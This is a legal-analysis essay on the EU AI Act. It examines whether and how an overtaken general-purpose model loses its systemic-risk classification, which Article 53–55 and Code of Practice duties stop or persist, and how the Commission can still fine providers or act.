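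A model can stop meeting the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a), but the compute presumption in Article 51(2) means that its provider may not simply assume that it has. The presumption has to be rebutted, and the Commission judges rebuttals. Article 52(6) gives this reading a little more support, since the Commission can hardly keep its list of classified models up to date without sometimes reconsidering which models belong on it. The weak point is the lack of a procedure for a provider that tries to rebut the presumption long after its notification.

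The other middle position, which can be called the shrinking-duties reading, is that the classification may remain while the duties shrink. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate *systemic* risks, which Article 3(65) limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. When a model no longer has such capabilities, it may still be classified as having systemic risk, but its provider may have few such risks left to assess.

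How far the duties shrink depends on what "specific" means, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings. It could refer to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks. Older models present the same categories, so hardly any risk would then count as systemic, even in the most advanced models. It could refer to the level of risk, so that a risk is systemic if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. Or it could cover any risk that comes from an ability of the most advanced models, even one that ordinary models share, such as writing text.

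Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad third meaning as a matter of policy, because it would cover large-scale discrimination and hallucinations. But they conclude that the Act supports the second, since Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmark performance and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. Suppose an overtaken model from 2025 gives a would-be attacker about as much help as a dozen unremarkable models do. Under the second meaning, that risk is no longer systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms, whereas under the third it could remain systemic for as long as the model works.

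The duties would not all shrink equally. The evaluation, assessment and mitigation duties refer to systemic risk, but the incident reporting and cybersecurity duties do not, at least in the wording of Article 55. A provider would therefore have more trouble arguing that those two duties had shrunk to nothing.

A provision of the Code fits this position well.

Commitment 6 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) exempts signatories from applying the security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The Safety and Security chapter therefore still covers a model that has been overtaken, but requires less of its provider. This is only modest evidence that classification continues after a model is overtaken, because a model can trail an open competitor slightly and still be among the most advanced.

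The people who led the drafting of that chapter also took a narrow view of the duties. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the core of the definition is a risk specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover less advanced models too, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

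The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, set up a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds not based on compute. They also asked it to publish enforcement priorities that would limit the duties to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The statement's figure of 5 to 15 counts providers, and a single provider at the frontier may have half a dozen older models on the market. The figure is therefore compatible with any view of what happens to those models, although the statement seems at first to support the lapse reading. The requests are more informative. The chairs would have had less reason to ask for a faster way to contest the presumption if models left the class automatically on falling behind. Their request on enforcement priorities is close to the shrinking-duties reading, since they ask to limit the risks that the duties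 cover and do not mention removing models from the class. The chairs drafted the Code, not the Act, so this is only informed opinion about the law.

The readings would lead to different results in a fining case. Suppose the provider of the 2025 model stops its Article 55 work in January 2027 and the Commission opens proceedings that summer. On the lapse reading, the provider wins if it can prove that its model had fallen behind by January. On the decision reading, it loses because it did not ask the Commission first, though evidence that the model was far behind might reduce the fine. On the strict persistence reading, it loses, and asking would not have helped. On the shrinking-duties reading, the outcome depends on which work it stopped. It could defend dropping an evaluation for a risk that every ordinary model presents, but not failing to report a death.

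### Legal certainty

The biggest problem with the lapse reading is legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to tell what the law requires of them. Nobody has a duty to identify when a classification lapses. The provider has a reason to date the lapse early, the AI Office has a reason to date it late, and they may use different benchmarks. The Commission's leeway over which models count as the most advanced is tolerable when it gives a reasoned decision, but much less so when a provider has to guess what it would have decided on a particular day.

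Other definitions of the frontier show that a standard can move with the state of the art and still specify when a model drops out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It also quotes the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If a leading model came out in March 2025 and a better one was widely deployed that September, the older model would stay at the frontier until September 2026 under the Forum's definition. A law that used either definition would fix the length of the lag, though people could still argue about the benchmarks.

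The EU itself also has such a rule in its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's designation ends after a full year below the user threshold.

The lapse reading also works poorly for models that become among the most advanced again. A provider may keep training an older model until it catches up, and the Commission would still consider it the same model. The frontier could also fall, for example if regulators ordered the withdrawal of the two or three best models, and an unchanged older model would then be among the most advanced again. The text of Article 52(1) suggests that its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but the provider might not realise that its model's position had changed. An acceptance decision handles these cases much better, because it obliges the provider to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

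Even without such returns, it becomes unclear which models count as most advanced when capabilities plateau, as Hacker and colleagues observe. If ten models score within a few points of one another, the leader's next release might put all ten behind, or none.

The persistence and decision readings give providers more certainty because a provider can assume that its model is classified until it hears otherwise. Under the shrinking-duties reading, which falls in between, the provider knows that it has duties but has to judge which risks they still cover. That is a smaller uncertainty than not knowing whether it is regulated, and providers already make similar judgements when they decide which systemic risks their newest models present.

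### Proportionality and effectiveness

Proportionality counts against strict persistence. Under that reading, the number of classified models can only grow between changes to the threshold, however ordinary the older models have become. It also treats equally capable models differently depending on when their providers notified the Commission. EU law generally requires a good reason for treating comparable situations differently, and the notification date is not an obvious reason when the duties exist because of risk.

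The burden may be lighter than it looks, since the work has to be proportionate and an old model that poses little risk should need little of it. This argument supports the view that the duties persist, but only by bringing it closer to the view that they shrink.

Classification that ended automatically would make the duties less effective, which counts against reading the Act that way. If classification ended automatically, a company could end the duties for its own model by releasing a better one. It could then stop evaluating the older model, even though that model might still serve most of its customers and would have the same abilities and weaknesses as the day before. The application of a rule meant to control large-scale harm would then depend on the release schedule of the companies it regulates.

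If a model's classification lapsed automatically once it was overtaken, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, although Hacker and colleagues' criticism might suggest otherwise. A widely used older model would be an obvious candidate. But the Commission would have to notice each such model, gather evidence and take a decision, and the systemic-risk rules would not apply to the model until it did.

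A slower problem affects both the lapse reading and the shrinking-duties reading.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies often measure marginal risk, which is how much a model's risk differs from that of a chosen baseline. It warns that if the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. The warning concerns company practice, but a law that compares each model with the current leaders has the same weakness. A capability that seemed alarming in 2025 becomes unremarkable once every provider has it, and on these readings no provider then has to assess it.

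Keeping the classification in place also makes enforcement less effective, because the AI Office has limited staff and reviewing reports about forgotten models leaves less time for new ones. Hacker and colleagues accept that focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of risk is a legitimate reason to limit the duties to certain models. But they object that the Act presents this choice as a fact about where systemic risk can arise.

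### Which reading fits best

Whether classification ends by itself depends partly on how the model was classified. If the Commission designated the model on the Annex XIII criteria, it is hard to argue that the classification lapses automatically, because the decision is in force and the Act expressly provides a procedure for reviewing it. The same is largely true if the provider contested the classification and the Commission rejected its arguments. Under Article 52(3), such a model "shall be considered" to be one with systemic risk, and a provider cannot cancel a decision addressed to it by showing that a competitor's model scores higher on benchmarks.

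The argument that classification ends by itself is strongest for a model that had high-impact capabilities but was trained with less than 10^25 operations. No presumption applies to such a model, so nothing in Article 51 keeps it classified once its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. This case is nearly theoretical, because the Commission does not expect providers of such models to comply unless it has designated the model.

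Most of the models fall between these cases, because they were classified through the compute presumption without any decision. The decision reading fits the text best for them. It accounts for the present tense of Article 51(1) and the relative definition, which strict persistence cannot easily explain. It also gives effect to the presumption, which automatic lapse would make almost pointless for any model more than a year or so old. The shrinking-duties reading can also apply while the provider waits for a decision, because a provider can only assess the systemic risks that its model still presents.

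This is a moderate preference, not a confident prediction. The main objection is that Article 52 has no procedure for the decision this reading depends on. A court that gave great weight to the definitions could hold that the classification had lapsed, particularly if the model was years behind and had few users, while one that gave more weight to the procedures could hold that classification ends only through the express exits. Strict persistence seems the least likely of the three, because it requires a court to treat a model as having high-impact capabilities when everyone agrees that it does not.

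A provider takes a greater risk if it stops complying with Article 55 than if it continues. If it stops and the decision reading is correct, it has been in breach since the day it stopped, whereas continuing under the lapse reading only means spending money on work it did not owe. Providers of classified models may already have faced this problem in August 2026, when the AI Office sent them the additional questions that Mätzler describes. A company with several ageing models would have had to decide which of them its answers should cover.

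The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines as technology and markets develop. It could add a paragraph stating whether a classification ends when a model is overtaken and, if so, from what date and on whose initiative. Providers would then know which reading the AI Office intends to enforce.

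## What stops and what remains after a model loses its classification

Suppose the company that notified the Commission of a new frontier model in autumn 2025 put the model on the EU market on 1 October 2025. On 1 March 2027, the Commission informs the company that the model no longer belongs to the systemic-risk class, and the company keeps selling it. From that day, the company has no duties under Article 55 for this model, but it still has its duties under Article 53, and the Commission can still fine it for breaches during the previous 17 months.

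The Act has no provision on models that have left the systemic-risk class, so the consequences have to come from articles that the legislators wrote for other situations. Those consequences would be much the same if a court adopted the lapse reading, except that nobody could be sure when the model had left the class.

### The four extra duties

The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page places the extra duties on "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Once a model loses its classification, the company no longer fits that description for that model. In its Guidelines, the European Commission draws this conclusion about a provider whose arguments it has accepted. The same should apply when a model loses its classification in any other way, since the change in status is the same.

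The provider can therefore stop testing the model for dangerous abilities, even if better test methods appear. It can also remove safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Article 55 no longer requires the filter after 1 March, and the provider may want to remove it because it costs money to run and annoys some customers. Removing it would probably not bring the classification back, because the Commission disregards mitigations when it decides whether a model presents systemic risk. This gap matters for a model with many users, although contracts, other laws and the provider's reputation may give the provider reasons to keep the filter.

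Some safeguards may outlast the classification. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission make a provider's offer to mitigate a systemic risk binding by decision. Such a decision normally stands until the Commission withdraws it, so the provider should ask the Commission to lift it rather than assume it ended with the classification.

The duty to protect the model against cyberattack ends too. Signatories to the EU AI Office's Code undertake to keep up their security measures for a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. This undertaking most naturally ends with the classification, even if the provider has done neither, because the Safety and Security chapter defines "model" as a classified model. Little may change in practice if the provider stores the old model in the same data centres as its newer classified ones, which it still has to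 secure.

Article 55 applies to each model separately, so the company still has duties for any newer classified models. The declassified model can affect those duties. Under the Code, a signatory may have to update a classified model's Model Report after a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which can include a model without systemic risk if its capabilities and behaviour are close enough. If someone uses the 2025 model to attack a power grid in 2028, the provider may not have to report anything about that model, but it might have to reassess a classified model that resembles it.

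A provider can also choose to keep following the commitments for classified models, since the Guidelines allow providers of unclassified models to sign up to them. This would suit a company that expects its model to be classified again, or whose customers want the assurance.

### Incidents before and after the exit

Neither the Act nor the Code has a rule for an incident that is still open when the model loses its classification. Suppose the 2025 model contributes to a death, and the provider learns of this on 10 February 2027. A signatory to the Code has ten days to send the AI Office an initial report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the provider sends the initial report on 20 February, the first update is due by 20 March, when the model is no longer classified.

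Read literally, the rules let the provider stop reporting. It has no Article 55 duties for the model after 1 March, and the model is no longer a "model" in the Code's sense. The argument for finishing the reports is that the duty arose from an incident that happened while the model was still classified as having systemic risk. Article 55 also requires more than a single notice, because the provider must report relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures. This second view seems better, because otherwise a provider could benefit from investigating slowly, but it has little direct support in the text.

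Even on that view, the provider may have less to do than before. Under the Code, a signatory resolves an incident by taking corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk as the Act defines it, so the provider may only have to address the harm and write the final report. The Commission could avoid the argument by making its decision conditional on the provider completing any open reports.

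If the death happened in January 2027 but the provider learns of the model's involvement only in June, after the model has lost its classification, the reporting duty has probably never arisen, because the Code's deadlines run from the date the provider learns of that involvement. But Article 55 also required the provider to keep track of incidents while the model was classified, so if it missed this one because it was not looking, it breached that duty in January. Article 55 does not require a report of an incident that happens after the model loses its classification, however serious the harm.

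### Documentation

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation. Annex XI divides the contents into two sections, and Section 1 applies to all providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, Section 1 sets out the minimum information required, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The 2025 model's size has not changed, but its risk profile arguably has, so the provider may be able to justify giving less detail.

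Section 2 applies only to classified models, so the provider no longer has to comply with it. Under the corresponding measure in the Code, providers describe in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, and how other software incorporates the model.

The two parts overlap because Article 53, in the European Commission's text, requires the general documentation to include the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation". The provider can stop running new safety tests, but it cannot treat all the old results as Section 2 material.

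On the Commission's reading, a provider has to keep the general documentation up to date for the model's entire lifecycle. If the company retrains the 2025 model in 2028 to handle longer documents, it has to update the documentation. The provider also has to keep applying its copyright policy and keep the public summary of the training content available.

### How long the records have to last

Article 53 does not set a retention period. The fixed periods come from Article 54, which concerns providers established outside the EU, and from the Code.

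A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 54* page. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, a compliance vendor's paraphrase, adds that the ten years start when the provider places the model on the market. The representative also checks that the provider has fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, "where applicable", Article 55. After the model loses its classification, the provider still needs a representative, but the representative no longer has to check the Article 55 duties for that model.

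| Records | Who has to keep them | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the technical documentation, and the provider's contact details | Authorised representative of a provider from outside the EU | 10 years after the model's placing on the market | Article 54(3) |
| Earlier versions of the general model documentation | Signatories | 10 years after the model's placing on the market | Code, Transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 |
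| Detailed descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations | Signatories with classified models | At least 10 years after the model's placing on the market | Code, Safety and Security chapter, Measure 10.1 |
| Information about serious incidents | Signatories with classified models | At least 5 years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later | Code, Safety and Security chapter, Measure 9.4 |

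For the 2025 model, the ten-year periods end on 1 October 2035, whatever happens to its classification. If the provider writes its final report about the February death on 1 June 2027, it must keep the report until at least 1 June 2032. A provider based in the EU that has not signed the Code has no fixed period under any of these rules, but it must still be able to produce current documentation.

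The retention periods in the Safety and Security chapter probably still apply to existing records after a model loses its classification. A signatory might argue otherwise, again because of the chapter's definition of "model", but the ten years run from a date that losing the classification does not affect, and one purpose of the records is to prove that the provider did what it had to do. Deleting them would also be unwise while the Commission can still impose a fine.

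### Open-weight models

For some models with publicly available weights, losing the classification also removes general duties. Article 53(2) exempts qualifying open-source models from documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from the need for a representative. Both exemptions exclude models classified as having systemic risk, but nothing in the wording stops a provider from using them once its model loses that classification. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines expressly address a model that qualifies only after years in the class, but there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from an open-source model that was never classified.

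If the 2025 model qualified for the exemption, its provider could stop maintaining the Annex XI documentation, including Section 1, and the documentation for companies that build on the model. The provider would still need to have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities. The Code's Transparency chapter contains the same exemption, so a signatory's undertaking to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years presumably ends too. It is less clear whether a representative whose appointment ends must keep its copy for the rest of the ten years.

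Many models that people call open would not qualify. The European Commission requires a licence under which anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence fails this test, as does one that requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. A model also fails to qualify if its provider hosts it exclusively on the provider's own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there.

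The exemption also requires the provider to keep public the information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means for building it into other software. A provider that took this information offline would lose the exemption and have to resume the formal documentation.

### What the Commission can still do

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This covers records of past Article 55 work, so in 2028 the Commission could ask for the 2025 model's evaluations from 2026. It could also ask how the provider dealt with an incident that was still unresolved when the model lost its classification.

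The AI Office's power to test the model itself becomes narrower. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, the office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance if the documents are not sufficient, but it can investigate systemic risks only in classified models. Once the 2025 model loses its classification, the office could still test whether the documentation describes the model's abilities accurately, but it could not so easily run tests just to find out whether the model has become dangerous.

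An alert from the scientific panel may help with this. Article 90, in the European Commission's text, lets the panel alert the AI Office to any general-purpose model it suspects of posing a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Commission can then use its powers to assess the matter. A provider could object that the conditions in Article 92 still apply after an alert, and the text does not make clear whether they do.

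Once the 2025 model is declassified, the Commission might be able to use Article 93 to order it off the market but not to order its provider to restore a filter. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk, which by definition requires high-impact capabilities. Its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled has no such limit. Withdrawing an AI system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from the companies and people who use it or disabling it, according to the marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does not define these terms for models, but they presumably have similar meanings. The Commission may act only where "necessary and appropriate", and a provider would challenge a withdrawal if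 a filter would have been enough.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, the Commission can also order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. These measures can include stopping a model's supply. But the Commission first needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, so it cannot use this power if a declassified model turns out to be dangerous but its provider has complied with the Act throughout.

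### Fines for earlier breaches

Losing the classification does not cancel past breaches. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently "infringed" the Act, and does not require the model to still be classified when the Commission decides. The fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, so losing the classification helps the provider, because failing to do the work Article 55 requires stops being an infringement on the day the duty ends.

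The procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years begin when the conduct stops. If the provider never carried out adversarial testing on the 2025 model, its breach ended on 1 March 2027, so the Commission has until about 1 March 2032 to fine it.

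That date moves later whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue, because each step restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, which here means March 2037, not counting any time a case spends before the Court of Justice.

Under the lapse reading, the date when newer models overtook this one would determine both how long the breach lasted and when the five years began. The provider would probably have to prove that date years later, using whatever benchmark results still existed.

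A provider probably has only a weak claim to benefit from the later, milder treatment of its model. EU law does sometimes give an offender the benefit of a more lenient rule adopted after the offence, and a provider could argue that a higher compute threshold is such a rule. But a new threshold reflects changes in the state of the art and does not imply that the 2025 model was harmless in 2025. The argument is weaker still if the model lost its classification through an individual decision, because then the law itself has not changed.

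### How a model can be classified again

A declassified model can return to the class if its provider trains it further, because the added training counts toward its cumulative compute. If the 2025 model had left the class after the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, slightly more than 7 × 10^25 operations of further training would bring it above the new threshold. If the provider could foresee this, it might have to notify the Commission before the training finished.

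The Commission can also classify the model as having systemic risk again, even if its parameters have not changed, by designating it under the Annex XIII criteria. An alert from the scientific panel could prompt this, for example if the number of users had multiplied or criminals had found a new way to exploit the model.

If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the Article 55 duties restart when the provider learns of the designation. The restart date is less certain if the Commission reverses an earlier acceptance of the provider's arguments. The Guidelines state only that the model then "becomes" a classified model, but under their general rule for rejected arguments, the duties apply from when the model met the condition. If further training produced a frontier model in June and the provider hears of the reversal in September, the provider should assume that its duties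 restarted in June.

The Code's timetable does not fit a model that regains its classification. Signatories undertake to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. For the 2025 model, that date has long passed. Its provider would presumably have to produce an updated report promptly, which would be much easier if it had kept the old one. The provider of an open-weight model would lose its exemptions again and might have to reconstruct several years of documentation.

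### Companies that build on the model

A company that has built a product on the 2025 model can still obtain information about the model's capabilities and limitations, unless the open-source exemption applies. A signatory must answer the company's requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Article 53 does not expressly require the provider to announce that the model has lost its classification. But if the provider removes a safeguard, the model's limitations may change and the documentation must reflect this, so a customer who checks the documentation could learn of the change indirectly.

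Companies whose AI systems use a general-purpose model can also complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint about an Article 55 breach would have to concern the period when the model was classified.

### Companies that modify the model

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 2025 model, that threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The threshold stays the same if the original model loses its classification.

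The original model's status does matter if the modifier does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, for example because the provider has not disclosed it. The Guidelines then set the limit at a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is classified as a systemic-risk model, and a third of the Commission's own threshold of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. The limit therefore falls by a factor of 100 when the original loses its classification.

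Suppose a maker of medical software spends 10^24 operations adapting the 2025 model. If it does this in February 2027, it is below the limit and is not a provider of a general-purpose model. If it does the same work in April, it is well above the limit and becomes one. This makes little sense, since the original model is supposed to need less supervision after the exit. It also fits poorly with the general FAQ, in which the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

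The software company may be able to show that it stayed below the ordinary limit and does not need the substitute. If it knows that the 2025 model was once classified through the compute presumption, it knows that the training took more than 10^25 operations, a third of which is at least 3.3 × 10^24. But there is no public list where it could look up the model's history. The original provider could spare its customers this problem by disclosing the training compute. Even if the company does become a provider, its documentation and copyright duties cover only its modification.

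When a company modifies a classified model enough to become the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that this version has high-impact capabilities "as well". The Guidelines apply this presumption when the original "has been classified", which could include a model that has since lost its classification. But "as well" suggests that the original must still have high-impact capabilities, which a declassified model does not.

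A company that modifies the model may still have to notify the Commission. When a company starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train them towards the new model's total. If a company adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to the 2025 model, the total is 4.2 × 10^25, which is above the present threshold. The company would then have to argue that its version is not among the most advanced models, and it could cite the decision on the original if it knew about that decision. If the original had lost its classification because the threshold rose to 10^26, the modified version would be below the threshold too.

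A company that made such a large modification before March 2027 is in a worse position than the original provider. Its version is a separate classified model, so the decision on the original does not cover it and the company has to obtain its own decision.

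## How the duties change with age while a model stays classified

Suppose the 2025 model never leaves the class, and its provider, which has signed the Code, still sells it in 2027, long after newer models have overtaken it. On the decision reading, all four Article 55 duties continue until the Commission decides otherwise. But they may take much less work than in the model's first year, because the Code lets signatories drop some tasks for models that have fallen behind.

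Most of these rules depend on how a model compares with other models, and none mentions its age. The comparisons differ, so an old model can qualify for one exemption but not another.

### The work that continues throughout

Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, but the European Commission accepts that they may develop some mitigations once and apply them to all their models. This helps companies that sell several generations of models.

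The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how signatories do this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Under Measure 1.2 of that chapter, a signatory runs light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it chooses. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of further training, or the opening of the model to new users. The signatory also monitors the model in use and takes account of serious incidents. If the results are worrying, it has to assess the model more broadly or in more depth.

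The signatory may then have to repeat the full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every signatory does this before placing a model on the market, and again whenever certain conditions for updating the Model Report apply. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

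Under recital (c) of the chapter, how closely a signatory has to examine a model depends on how much systemic risk the model poses at each relevant stage of its life. A provider can therefore do less for an overtaken model, but only if the risk has fallen, which a lower place in the rankings does not prove. If the 2025 model becomes the cheap default in millions of phones, its reach grows, and the chapter treats reach as a possible contributor to systemic risk. The provider might then have to scrutinize the model more than when it was at the frontier.

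A model's age can probably affect the trigger points for the light tests most, because the Code sets no minimum frequency for these tests. A signatory could run them monthly in the first year and twice a year afterwards. It would have to describe and justify this schedule in its Framework, the document explaining how it manages systemic risk across its models. It reviews the Framework at least once a year, taking into account how its models are developed, sold and used.

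A schedule like this involves the kind of judgement that Martino Lena (2026) wants providers to disclose. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, she argues that AI safety depends partly on decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true for signatories, who commit to tracking the key decisions in their risk assessment and showing them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office may not think to ask about a model that no longer attracts attention.

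Some of the continuing work could become harder as a model ages. Commitment 5 requires safeguards to be robust enough against deliberate attacks throughout the model's lifecycle. A filter that stopped the known attacks in 2025 may not stop those of 2027. The signatory would then have to improve the filter or show that the risk is acceptable without it.

The other is monitoring. Measure 3.5 suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, it has to monitor the model there too. For an old model, this evidence may be more useful than the original evaluations, which testers designed around the uses they expected at launch. The AI Office has encouraged such monitoring. At a meeting with signatories in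 July 2026, it presented ways to include usage data in systemic-risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months if the model is "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". The comparison is only with the signatory's own models. Once the provider of the 2025 model has released enough better ones, the six-monthly requirement ends, regardless of how the model compares with other companies' models.

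The Code does not specify how many models count as "amongst" the most capable. If a company sells a large model, a medium one and last year's large one, last year's model might be more capable than the medium one. The company could reasonably argue that only its current flagship counts, but the Code's plural wording suggests that more than one model can.

Even a signatory's best model does not need the six-monthly update in three cases:

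- its capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

The first exception removes much of the rule's effect. A provider that leaves its model unchanged after launch never owes a six-monthly update, even if the model is the best in the world, so being overtaken does not change what the provider owes under this rule. The rule matters for models that providers keep adjusting, because each update also requires the full assessment process.

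Suppose the provider sent its report for the 2025 model on 1 October 2025 and made a dozen small changes over the winter, none important enough to require an update. The next report is due by 1 April 2026 and must cover the combined effect of all twelve. If the provider launches a better model on 20 April, it can skip the April report under the second exception. After that launch, the 2025 model is probably no longer among the provider's best. The provider can then make another dozen small changes with no fixed date for reporting their combined effect, though its continuous assessment should detect a real increase in risk.

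Other updates depend on events, and a model's age does not affect them. A signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions under which the signatory had said its justification would fail has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
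- the model's use, or the way companies build it into products, has changed materially or will do so;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments have cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, test methods have improved materially, or the assessment seems materially inaccurate for some other reason.

Several of these can happen to a model that its provider has not changed for two years. A customer might connect it to laboratory equipment, or outsiders might write software that lets it carry out long tasks by itself. The Code requires evaluators to be as skilled as likely misusers at getting the most out of a model, so results from 2025 can understate what the model can do once misusers have better tools.

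Read literally, the example about test methods would require a new report on every classified model still on sale whenever there was a major advance in testing. A narrower reading seems better, because the examples illustrate a general condition that the justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the 2025 tests found that the model was far from useful to a bioterrorist, a more precise test would hardly change the conclusion. Recital (a) of the chapter supports this reading, since it accepts less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. But if the 2025 result was close, the provider should test again.

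The signatory has a reasonable time to complete an update after it learns of the event. If it is releasing a model change that requires an update, it has to finish the assessment and the report before the release. In either case, it normally gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its final approval.

### Comparison with a safe reference model

The "similarly safe or safer" status in the third exception has other advantages, on the idea that a model needs less outside scrutiny if it is no more dangerous than one whose risks are already acceptable. Signatories make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, and they must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore have the status for manipulation but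 not for cyberattacks.

The signatory starts by choosing a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code treats this condition as met for the signatory's own models, and for other models only if the signatory has everything it would need to assess them itself, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

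The chapter came out on 10 July 2025. In the statement published with the EU AI Office's Code that day, the chairs named o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Because they were already on the market, all three meet the first condition without having gone through the Code's assessment. The drafters may have thought that time on the market was evidence of safety. That would be weak evidence for these models, which had been on sale for only a few months, so any assurance that they are safe has to come mostly from the condition about other grounds for concern.

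This cut-off is about three weeks earlier than the Act's date for older models. A model launched on 20 July 2025 therefore benefits from the transition in Article 111(3), but must pass the full assessment before it can be a safe reference model.

To count as similarly safe or safer, another model must also meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and small increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The signatory must allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty.

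An overtaken model may not qualify for the exemptions unless its provider improves its safeguards. If the provider of the 2025 model launches a successor in spring 2026 and the successor passes the full assessment, the successor can be the reference model. The 2025 model will probably score lower on every benchmark. But the provider may have found the successor's risks acceptable only because the successor had much better safeguards. If the 2025 model lacks those safeguards, it could be the more dangerous of the two despite its lower scores. The provider would then have to add them to the 2025 model or do without the exemptions.

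The 2025 model can itself serve as the reference model for a small, cheap model from 2027 that performs about as well, which gives the provider a reason to maintain its assessment of the old model. If researchers discover on 1 February 2027 that the 2025 model gives real help with a nerve agent, it may lose its status as a reference model for that risk. If it does, the provider has until 1 August to find another reference model for the small one. Otherwise it must apply the whole chapter to the small model, including every part of the assessment that it skipped.

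For a model with the status, a signatory does not need to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate the model during a full assessment;
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the six-monthly updates, if the status covers every identified risk;
- publish a summary of the Model Report.

The signatory must still run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and give the AI Office the report, which must explain why the model meets the conditions. For an overtaken model, the exemption from outside evaluation matters mainly when an event forces a new full assessment.

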